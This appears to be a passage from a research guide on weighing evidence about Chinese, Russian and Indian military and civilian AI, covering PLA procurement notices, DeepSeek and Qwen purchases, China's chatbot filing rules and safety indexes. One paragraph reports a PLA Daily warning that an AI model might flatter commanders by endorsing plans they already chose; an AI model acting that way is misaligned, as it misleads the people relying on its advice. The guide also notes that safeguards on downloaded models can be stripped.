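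Chinese military enthusiasts have long supplied some of the best evidence that a weapon exists. In December 2024 they filmed what many analysts took to be a new stealth fighter flying over two cities. That was enough to class the aircraft as "tested" before any official had announced it. Two months later the internet regulator, the PLA's political department and eight other bodies issued the Measures for Managing the Dissemination of Military Information on the Internet, in force since 1 March 2025. *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead* (Hope, 2025) goes through them article by article. The measures ban posts containing military secrets, defense-industry secrets or any unpublished military information, including information about weapons tests, exercises, deployments and the structure of units. They also require platforms to verify military-themed accounts and keep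 records of the people behind them.

Experts disagreed about how much the rules would change. In *China tightens screws on what can be shared online about its military*, James Char, a PLA specialist in Singapore, told CNN's Gan that they mostly wrote existing practice into law, although they might discourage bystanders from posting troop movements. Joseph Wen, an analyst in Taipei, thought Beijing was giving up a "wink and nod" approach to enthusiasts. The regulator has since enforced the rules, and in October 2025 it published the results of an investigation into military-themed accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued the results of an investigation*. But in July 2026, Morris's *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* still counted Chinese social media users among the best sources on new PLA equipment.

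Morris, a former RAND analyst now at the Asia Society, also reviewed the PLA's own writings. Unlike purchase records, textbooks and operating rules can show how officers are supposed to use a technology such as AI.

| PLA source | Latest edition or status | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| *Science of Military Strategy*, the main strategy textbook | 2013 (most authoritative), 2020 | The 2020 edition mostly repeats older ideas |
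| *Science of Campaigns*, on conducting large operations | 2006 | Predates military AI and the PLA's 2016 reorganization |
| *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, on the missile force | 2004 | Predates the force's promotion to a full service |
| Joint operations guidelines | Issued on a trial basis in November 2020 | Full text never released |
| *China Military Science*, a leading journal | Apparently no longer open to the public | Recent strategic debate is missing |
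| *Air Force News* and *People's Navy* | Access ended several years ago | Detail on individual services is missing |
| *PLA Daily* | Open | Little on how new technology would work in war |
| Regional commands' accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network | Open | Official selection of exercises and drills |

At an unofficial meeting, PLA officers suggested to Morris that no new edition of the strategy textbook was coming. The gap in public sources is therefore worst where AI matters most, in how the PLA would run a campaign. The PLA has written openly for years about "intelligentization", its term for modernizing its forces with AI and related technologies, but its public textbook on campaigns is 20 years old, so an analyst who quotes it on drones or AI is extrapolating.

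American decisions have widened the gap. For decades a CIA service translated foreign newspapers, broadcasts and military writings, and libraries could subscribe to it. The CIA ended the public version in 2013, partly because of its cost and copyright problems. Morris adds that US-funded research centers are releasing less of their work on the PLA.

### Russia

Russian government websites began blocking foreign visitors in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Brussee, the blocks were a defense against floods of junk traffic meant to knock the sites offline. A Russian connection gets around many of these blocks but can be hard to find. Brussee had to leave Russia out of his test because his supplier no longer offered Russian connections.

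Data that Russia withholds are a bigger problem, because researchers can't reach them through any internet connection. In 2022 the customs service stopped publishing detailed trade figures, the finance ministry stopped breaking down its monthly spending in detail, and the government let companies hide information that might expose them to sanctions. Customs figures would have helped show how many chips and cameras Russia was importing, and company accounts would have shown which AI firms depended on defense contracts. Researchers can rebuild part of the trade picture from leaked or commercially sold customs records and from the export figures of China, Turkey and other partners, but these sources miss smuggled and mislabeled goods. The defense ministry can also buy through closed procedures, so the tender searches that work for China turn up much less in Russia.

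The war has produced evidence that peacetime secrecy would have hidden. Soldiers, volunteer drone builders and military bloggers post on Telegram, a messaging app with public channels, often well before any official statement. Someone raising money for a drone workshop, for example, has a reason to exaggerate both the army's shortages and the workshop's success, and the "false information" law applies on Telegram too. Analysts can often confirm where a video was filmed by matching buildings and tree lines with satellite images, but they have more trouble establishing what the software did. A box drawn around a vehicle on a drone's video feed suggests that the software was tracking it, but a person may have picked the target. Access to Telegram is also uncertain, because Russia began restricting it in 2025, starting with voice calls.

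Captured equipment is harder to fake. Ukrainian investigators take Russian drones and missiles apart and publish lists of their components, and independent groups such as Conflict Armament Research document weapons in the field. Markings on a chip can show who made it and roughly when. A processor suited to image recognition shows that the drone could have run image-recognition software, but proving that it did requires the contents of its memory. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing foreign parts because it wants tighter sanctions. Wreckage is also a skewed sample, since it comes disproportionately from weapons that were shot down or failed to explode.

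None of this helps much with civilian AI. For that, the main Russian sources are companies' own reports, government strategies and the local press.

### India: closed or under-read?

India has competitive elections, publishes many official records in English and gives its citizens a legal right to request others. Members of Parliament question ministers in writing, and both houses publish the replies online. The replies can show how much a ministry has spent on a face-recognition system or which states use it, and a named minister is responsible for each reply's accuracy. Many replies only repeat an earlier press release, however, and ministers can refuse to give details on security grounds.

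The Comptroller and Auditor General, India's counterpart to the GAO, compares what the government paid for with what it got. Its reports are among the few Indian sources that can show a system failed. They often come out years after the purchase. For some years starting in the late 2010s, the auditor also kept its defense reports off its website, although Parliament still received them.

India's central and state governments publish tenders online, and its armed forces post requests for information from industry. Listed arms makers such as Bharat Electronics announce large orders to the stock exchanges, which is good evidence that a system has been ordered. These filings can be harder to reach in a crisis. India's two main exchanges temporarily limited access from abroad during the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025.

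Press briefings are the easiest Indian source to find and among the weakest. Officials often say that the forces have "inducted" a system, which can mean anything from a handover ceremony to regular use by many units. It helps to look for a matching tender, order or parliamentary answer.

The Right to Information Act of 2005 could fill some of these gaps, but only citizens can use it, so foreign researchers need an Indian partner. Section 8 lets any public body refuse to provide information whose release would harm national security. Section 24 exempts a list of security and intelligence organizations from the law, except for information about allegations of corruption or human rights violations. The list includes the Defence Research and Development Organisation, which develops much of India's military technology, and CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency. The army, navy and air force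 are not on it, so they have to justify a refusal under section 8.

The law therefore closes off much of India's defense research. India's civilian AI seems to be overlooked mainly because few people read the records. Parliamentary answers, state tenders and court cases about welfare or policing software are mostly public, and many are in English, yet India has fewer recorded AI incidents per internet user than China. A researcher could test this explanation with little effort by searching one state's records and local-language press for a single year and counting the cases missing from the incident databases. The findings might still be limited, because Indian records show what the government bought more clearly than how well it worked.

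### Common errors

Machine translation now lets anyone search Chinese, Russian and Hindi documents. The remaining mistakes tend to involve technical terms. The Russian phrase *prinyat na vooruzhenie* is often translated as "entered service", but it refers to a formal decision to adopt a weapon. A reader could therefore think a weapon has been issued to users when it has only been ordered. The Chinese word for "unmanned" does not imply autonomy. Morris argues that it is harder to judge who wrote a text and whether it is official guidance or one officer's speculation, and he doubts that automated tools can do this reliably. The tools are improving quickly, but someone who can't read the original has little way to tell when they are wrong.

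State media exaggerate but are still useful. Wen called the PLA's official outlets some of the most prolific military media in the world, and their photographs can show which unit has a new vehicle. Their praise is much less reliable. If *PLA Daily* describes a successful exercise with intelligent drones, the exercise probably took place, but the article doesn't establish that the drones did anything intelligent. Criticism in the same newspaper deserves more trust, because its editors have little reason to invent problems.

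Circular citation makes one source look like many. The claim that American research helped to close Chinese databases appears in Bloomberg, The China Project, a statement by CSET, and CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023), but all four lead back to the same Wall Street Journal report. CSET and CNAS were among the think tanks involved, but both relied on the newspaper for Beijing's motives, so neither independently confirms the claim.

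Details also change when a claim is repeated. Li wrote that more than half of Chinese government websites are "no longer" accessible from abroad, citing a February study whose figures match Brussee's. "No longer" implies a decline, but Brussee had no comparable earlier data. The MERICS report had found 74% of 517 government sites reachable from abroad, but those were the most visited ones, whereas Brussee's later test included thousands of small local sites.

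A program can exist even if no public document describes it. China never published the five-year plan for science and innovation that was due in 2022, but this isn't taken as a sign that it stopped planning its science. By counting gaps in the serial numbers of Chinese policy documents, MERICS found that the share of documents the State Council, China's cabinet, made public fell from 88% in 2015 to 68% in 2022. Messingschlager warns that such gaps are not random, since politically sensitive material is more likely to disappear. A search that finds no Chinese document on a military AI system is therefore very weak evidence that the system doesn't exist.

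It is equally weak evidence that China is hiding one. Hope noted that Beijing had tightened censorship before several past military operations and asked whether the 2025 rules were another such sign, but concluded that the question could not be answered at the time. Most disappearances have more ordinary causes. MERICS tested 3,863 links to official documents from 2021 and found that about 22% no longer worked two years later. Most failures came from website updates or sites that would not load. A working site had removed the document in only 2% of cases.

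## Judging claims about China's military AI

The PLA publishes almost nothing about how well its AI works, but it openly advertises for much of what it wants to buy. Outsiders therefore learn about China's military AI mostly from purchase notices, speeches and official newspapers.

### Doubts about officers, and about the software

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization as moving from mechanization (modern vehicles, ships and aircraft) to "informatization" (connecting them with networks and data) to "intelligentization" (using AI). According to CSET, the PLA is now working on the last two at the same time, so a project with "intelligent" in its name may consist largely of servers and cabling.

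AI matters to the PLA because of how the PLA expects to fight. In its theory of "system destruction warfare", an army can paralyze the enemy's forces without destroying them one by one, by hitting the sensors, communication networks and command posts that let those forces work together. The army has to find these targets in large amounts of satellite images, radio signals and drone video, then choose a weapon before they move. Decision support systems, software that gathers and analyses information and suggests options to a commander, could speed this up. Examples include the United States' Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Delta.

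The PLA also doubts its own officers, and CSET concludes that it sees decision support partly as a way to compensate for their weaknesses. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. Since the mid-2010s, Chinese military media have complained of "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy their troops or cope with surprises.

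Experienced commanders have since become scarcer at the top. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two members of the Central Military Commission with substantial operational experience. Lim (2026) argues in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that Xi Jinping's distrust of his own army explains both the purges and the push for AI. That is plausible but hard to test. Xi could have purged the generals over corruption or loyalty, and the PLA was requesting decision support systems at least three years earlier.

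The PLA is looking for software to make up for its commanders' shortcomings, while its newspaper repeatedly says that software won't replace commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for phrases such as "the commander decides". The number of articles that left the final decision to a human rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number about AI rose from 967 to 2,513. That is an increase from about five to six per hundred AI articles, so most of the growth came from the newspaper writing more about AI. Lim also cautions that the Central Military Commission controls the paper. The counts therefore show a position that the institution has repeatedly authorized, but can't show what officers believe.

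Some PLA writers worry about the software. On 9 June 2026, *PLA Daily* warned about AI flattery, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reported that the newspaper called this a "severe threat" because a model might endorse a plan that a commander had already chosen and ignore the alternatives. The problem would be particularly bad for an army that wants AI to correct poor judgment, since a flattering model would reinforce it. The *PLA Daily* article also described generative AI as rapidly entering command, intelligence work and wargaming, but this is the writer's assumption and doesn't establish that any unit relies on such a model.

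Xi wants China's work on military AI to go faster. On 30 July 2026 he told the Politburo that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). "Gradually build" implies that the system doesn't exist yet. Xi also called for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions. Varma says "unmanned technologies" broadly means AI tools, but unmanned systems aren't always autonomous, so a mention of drones in the speech isn't necessarily a mention of AI.

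### What the PLA asks for

CSET's study of requests for proposal is the most detailed public account of what the PLA wants from AI. Its researchers used keywords and a small OpenAI language model to pick out more than 9,000 AI-related documents from procurement documents that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The model then translated each one into English and extracted the main details. The researchers read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese text for the requests they analyzed. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and left most robots, autonomous vehicles, satellites and chips for later reports.

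The requests vary widely. One PLA buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to pick out submarines in sonar recordings or to predict unrest abroad from news and social media. One request was for a library of faces and voices for making deepfakes, drawing on material in at least ten languages. Another was for a security system with over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Some requests concern internal security more than war, including one for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

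Most of the requests involve small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. CSET takes this as a sign that they are for experiments and prototypes, and that the PLA may not expect much from any one of them. CSET found no requests for major weapons systems. A reader could easily mistake the total of 9,000 requests for 9,000 AI weapons.

The total also depends on a generous definition of AI. CSET's researchers counted a document if the purchase might involve AI, hardware that could support it, or data collection. They included some requests about space even though "algorithm" might have meant ordinary orbital mechanics and the Chinese word for "target" might have meant any object that a sensor detects. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) used only two keywords, roughly "smart" and "intelligence", and found 1,617 tenders among more than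 850,000 records going back to 2020. This is less than a fifth of CSET's total, even though Datenna's records cover a period more than twice as long. Neither number measures the size of the PLA's AI effort.

CSET did not count the requests by task or technique, because many were vague or combined several. Its remark that the PLA emphasizes finding American ships and submarines is therefore an impression from reading many of the documents, and the study does not show what share of the requests concerns targeting. The dataset has no classified documents. The notices are no longer online, and CSET omits references to individual ones because they are sensitive, so anyone who repeats a quotation from the study is relying on CSET's copy. CSET does invite readers to get in touch.

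### Who wins the contracts

A request becomes better evidence once the PLA names a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), also from CSET, covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, which named 1,560 winning organizations. The researchers used company websites and business registers to find out who owned the 338 organizations that had won at least twice.

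Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing on civilian companies and universities to strengthen the armed forces. It grew out of a nearly opposite idea from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods, hoping this would help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defense plans. Chinese officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the aims.

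The award notices suggest that civilian suppliers now matter, although the old arms industry still leads. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won 90 contracts, more than any other company, and 11 of the top 15 winners were state-owned firms or research institutions with defense ties. Of the 338 repeat winners, 243 (72%) were "nontraditional vendors", companies that don't describe themselves as state-owned. Together they won the most contracts, but theirs averaged about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned firms.

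The 72% is not a reliable measure of the share of private firms, because it depends on what companies say about themselves. The nontraditional vendor with the most contracts, iFlytek Digital, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its stake to a group whose ultimate owners included iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many vendors in this category almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. They also found that all three types of bidder won about 61–63% of the contracts they bid for. These similar rates may not show that competition is fair, because each notice lists only the three best bids, so most of the losers could be missing. It is unclear whether the fusion policy caused any of these patterns.

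The sums are small by military standards. The 2,090 notices that gave a value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They call this a 16% increase, but by their own counts it is 20%. These counts cover only published notices, so total AI spending could have grown much faster or slower.

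An award notice supports only the claim that the PLA has ordered a system. For example, iFlytek Digital won a contract for an "auxiliary decision-support system", so a careful writer could say that the PLA had ordered one. Even a signed contract is little evidence of quality. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private firm, had won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek models, but in February 2026 the PLA banned it from bidding for a year because it had submitted falsified documents.

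### DeepSeek, Qwen and other commercial models

Since 2024 the PLA has increasingly asked for commercial language models by name. Many of these are open-weight, so a military unit can download one and run it on a network with no internet connection. The table lists notices described in McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account by the Indian news agency IANS of a report to the US Congress.

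| Date | Models named | Purpose | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Work on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range, where personnel practice attacks and defense | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen | Laboratory research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, analysis of images and flight paths | McFaul and Bresnick |
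| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range | IANS |

These notices all belong at the "announced" level. The two for a cyber range may describe the same purchase, since both accounts quote the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The PLA might have reused standard wording in a second notice, or one of the dates might be wrong. Anyone adding up examples from several reports could count one project twice.

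Notices like these are also rare. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens that named DeepSeek over about six months of 2025, on a procurement platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. It also reports that pilots of some systems had already begun, which would put those systems at "tested". Reuters saw the findings early but could not verify all the tenders, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. China's defense ministry and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

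The report to Congress came out on 20 November 2026, after the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The PLA's purchases are a secondary subject of the report, but they support the committees' argument that depending on these models is dangerous.

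The purchases don't show that the developers cooperate with the PLA. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States and has never paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. A PLA unit could use Qwen in the same way without Alibaba knowing.

The committees' claim about Zhipu, a leading Beijing developer, would be more serious if true. They wrote that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited the company's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit have a line of contact, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The public annex on the visits is less than a page long, and any further detail may be in the report's classified annex, so outsiders can't check the claim for now.

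The evidence that the PLA uses American models is similar. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defense industry had built intelligence tools with models from Meta and OpenAI, among others. Confirming this estimate would require the tools themselves or records from their operators. The word "reportedly" in TechRadar's headline *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* usually means that an outlet is passing on someone else's account, so it helps to find the original.

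### A DeepSeek swarm, stage by stage

McFaul and Bresnick also mention a PLA request for a "DeepSeek-enabled" command and control system for an "unmanned [vehicle] cluster". The request could easily become a headline about China's DeepSeek drone swarms. The table shows how far the public evidence goes.

| Stage | Public evidence for this system | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | McFaul and Bresnick's description of the request | The notice itself, with its date, buyer and technical requirements |
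| Ordered | None | An award notice that matches the request |
| Tested | None; the pilots that the Jamestown Foundation mentions may be of other systems | Footage or a report of a dated trial |
| Issued to users | None | Photographs or training reports from a known unit |
| Used in practice | None; the House committees identified no live operation with DeepSeek | Operational logs, or captured equipment with its memory intact |
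| Shown to work | None | An independent trial under jamming, with failures counted |

The evidence shows only an announcement, and even that depends on two analysts' reading of a document they don't link to. The analysts added "vehicle" in brackets to clarify their translation, so the cluster could consist of aircraft, boats, ground robots or a mixture.

The description also leaves DeepSeek's role unclear. A language model might turn an officer's typed order into tasks for each vehicle, or summarize their reports. Keeping the vehicles in formation takes constant, very fast corrections, which engineers normally leave to simpler software. Even if the PLA showed a working swarm, the language model might contribute very little, so outsiders would still want to see the swarm perform with the model switched off.

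A search for the award notice may find nothing. The award data that McFaul and colleagues collected end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek became widely known. Companies that do well on a public contract can also get follow-on work through invitation-only or secret contracts. A successful prototype may therefore disappear from the public record just as it becomes important, which makes it hard to distinguish from one that failed.

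The evidence supports only the claim that the PLA has asked for a system that uses DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. The evidence for the Pentagon's own swarm software goes only slightly further, since the claim that testing had begun came from a Pentagon official.

### Who has reasons to shade the picture

The PLA writes its own procurement notices, so they are good evidence no matter who quotes them. The interests of the people quoting them mostly affect which notices they choose and how much they exaggerate what the notices show.

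The committees want to limit the spread of Chinese models in the United States and build an American alternative. The two chairmen, both Republicans, compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid to remove. The title of the report's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), suits a campaign more than an inquiry. A PLA request for "intelligent attack" helps the committees' case more than a request for help with medical records, but they included both.

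McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter controls on chip exports in an article published just before a House committee was due to discuss them. They concede that the notices don't allow comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted, but they also write that their findings show the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases". Their examples are requests, which come several stages before deployment. CSET's longer study is more careful, and states that requests can't show whether a solution worked or whether the PLA adopted it. Its recommendations are not all hawkish, and include talks between Washington and Beijing about the responsible use of decision support systems.

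There is less independent confirmation than one might expect from the number of publications. Bresnick and McFaul worked on both CSET studies and the article on chips, and the Jamestown Foundation also relied on PLA procurement notices. Datenna and Recorded Future sell this kind of research to clients, who are presumably more likely to pay for reports of a threat than for reports that find little to worry about. Much of this work could be right, but a mistake in translating or classifying a notice could affect all of it.

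Chinese state media have to make the PLA look both modern and firmly under human and Party control, so *PLA Daily* can praise intelligent warfare and, on the same page, promise that commanders will stay in charge. The paper's criticism, including its warning about flattery, deserves more trust than its praise.

The Chinese government says AI should not replace human decisions on the battlefield, although its position in international talks on autonomous weapons is more complicated. The Chinese military has said that it uses AI on multiple weapon platforms, including unmanned ones, but Beijing disputes some American claims about the underlying technology. In September, US agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers of copying capabilities from American models on a large scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and China rejected the accusation the next day, according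 to the Associated Press (2026).

The promise about human decisions is hard to check against purchase notices. A military can use software that suggests targets without breaking the promise, because an officer can still approve each one. Whether that approval involves real scrutiny depends on how much time officers have to review each suggestion and how often they reject one. Neither the PLA nor the Pentagon publishes figures for these.

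## Judging claims about China's civilian AI and its safety practices

Outsiders can examine China's civilian AI much more directly than the PLA's, and in one respect more directly than America's. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while American companies have released some open-weight models but not their best ones. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked behind only two versions of Claude on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models.

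Once testers have downloaded a model, the developer can't change their copy. But they need enough hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even if compressed to four bits each, so few universities could easily run it. Testers also can't tell from the weights what data the developer used for training.

Chinese developers also often publish technical papers. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, explained the training method and included safety tests. DeepSeek reported that the model alone was about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that it was safer with the filters DeepSeek adds to its online service. Anyone claiming that a DeepSeek model is unsafe should therefore specify whether the tests used the downloaded model or the online service.

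The limits on foreign access that China was considering in July could have ended some of this openness. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, relayed a Reuters report that the limits might cover open-weight models too. But in late October Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, described new Chinese export controls as "not the end of open weight". Concordia is a Beijing organization that does AI safety research and advising, and its newsletter is one of the main English sources on AI safety in China.

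### Users, factories and government offices

China had more than 700 million generative AI users by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The figure comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a government-controlled body. Xinhua's Chinese report on the same release, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026), describes the figure as an estimate, but the English version does not.

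CNNIC also put the "penetration rate" at over 50%, which its earlier figures indicate is a share of the whole population. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gave 602 million AI users and a rate of 42.8% six months earlier, which implies a base of about 1.4 billion people. As a share of China's 1.125 billion internet users, 700 million AI users would be about 62%.

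The number of AI users also depends on how a user is defined. CNNIC normally counts anyone aged six or over who has been online in the past six months as an internet user. If it treats AI the same way, someone who tried a chatbot once in that period counts as much as someone who uses one all day. About 76% of users ask AI questions and 48% use it on images or videos, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026).

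Figures for businesses are vaguer. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) cites a report that more than 30% of manufacturers "above designated size" have adopted AI. In Chinese statistics, this phrase normally means companies with at least 20 million yuan (just under $3 million) in annual revenue, so the figure leaves out most small workshops. A factory with one camera that spots scratches might also count the same as one that runs its whole production line with AI.

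There seems to be no public national figure for government use of AI, and China publishes nothing like the American inventory of federal AI uses. Many local governments announced in early 2025 that they were installing DeepSeek models, and Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees" to handle paperwork. These announcements show that officials had access to a system, but not how much work it did.

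### How a chatbot gets its filing number

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This requirement applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". The rules don't define either phrase, but in practice the requirement covers all AI services open to the public, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026). A company that uses a model only internally is exempt, so a Chinese counterpart of Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" would not appear in the CAC's register.

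The process has five main steps:

1. The company works out which filings it needs. A generative AI product usually needs two, one for its algorithms with the national CAC and one for the AI service through a provincial office, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain. For the second, an app that merely calls a model someone else has filed needs only a lighter local registration.
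2. It submits its business license, the identity of the person responsible for the algorithm, a description of the product, its number of monthly users and its protections for minors. It also assesses its own security on a CAC template, which differs by type of algorithm.
3. For a large model, it adds its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
4. The local CAC office discusses the model with the company and tests it, often over several rounds. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this step.
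5. If the filing succeeds, the company gets a number and has to display it with the model's name in the app or on its product page. It must report later changes within ten working days.

The test is mostly about what the model says, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. Guidance issued in 2024 by China's cybersecurity standards committee, which the 2025 national standard builds on, listed 31 risks. The list began with content that violates "core socialist values" and also covered discrimination, business secrets, personal rights and accuracy. Companies needed at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, such as harmless ones about Chinese history.

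The CAC publishes the names of the algorithm, company and product, along with the algorithm's type, main purpose and filing number. It does not publish the self-assessment, test questions or keyword list. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials check the submissions, and doubt that the authorities have the capacity to verify them all. The register is therefore good evidence that a company has permission to offer a service, but poor evidence that the service is safe or that anyone uses it.

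By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps had completed the lighter registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reported that 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024. The total rose to 748 by the end of 2025.

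These figures are easily confused with other totals. China had released more than 1,500 large models by the end of 2025, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about twice the number of filed services. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries in the separate algorithm register in November 2025, including recommendation systems unrelated to chatbots. Tencent had 33 entries and DeepSeek only two, so the number of entries is a poor guide to a company's importance. DeepSeek first appeared there in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it famous, so the register can occasionally give outsiders early notice.

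### The Chinese and British registers

Pi and colleagues compared China's system with the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which has been mandatory for central government since February 2024. The two cover almost entirely different things, so the British register is not simply a more open version of the Chinese one.

| | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Companies' services for the public | Tools that public bodies use |
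| Effect on launch | No launch without a filing | None |
| Outside check | By the regulator | None |
| What the public can read | Names, type, purpose and filing number | How the tool works, its data, purpose and expected effects |
| Format | Batches of Word documents | Searchable website |
| Size in 2025 | 5,822 algorithms | About 80 tools |

Britain's register lists some of the software that officials use but not commercial chatbots, while China's lists commercial chatbots but not the software that officials use. Britain's register publishes more, and China enforces its register more strictly, so comparing them on only one of these measures would favour one country.

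The British entries also show that detailed disclosure can be out of date. In 2022, two police forces registered a tool for predicting domestic abuse, listing its data sources and 46 risk factors, and promised an impact assessment before using it. In 2025 the entry still had no assessment and no note that the project was on hold, which Pi and colleagues learned from another source.

### What developers disclose about dangerous behavior

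The newest independent comparison of companies' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June and had seven outside experts grade it. The table compares three American and three Chinese developers, with overall scores out of 4.3.

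| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | D- | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | F | C- | C- | D- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | D | D | D | D- |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published whistleblower policy | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
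| Answered FLI's survey | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. None of the three Chinese developers had published one. But the American lead comes mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2.01). Elon Musk's xAI had a framework but scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, and the French company Mistral scored lowest.

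The index measures disclosure better than safety. FLI admits that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Some indicators also favor Western companies, such as credit for joining a G7 reporting process or the EU's code of practice. FLI warns that a fair comparison is difficult because American developers tend to make voluntary commitments, whereas Chinese developers follow government standards and drafts, so it gave the graders a summary of the Chinese rules. One of the seven graders, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing.

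American disclosure also has serious gaps. OpenAI acknowledged that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". One reviewer complained that Anthropic had no independent audit of its safety evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, so the value of a published framework depends on whether the company is willing to follow it.

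Chinese developers have disclosed more since the index came out. In August Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced that its GLM-5.3 model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the company also published the model's scores on hacking tests and a ledger of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects. OpenAI and Anthropic make organizations register before using the models most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai gave up that kind of control when it released the weights. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and the company can't recall it, so testing before release matters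 even more for an open-weight model.

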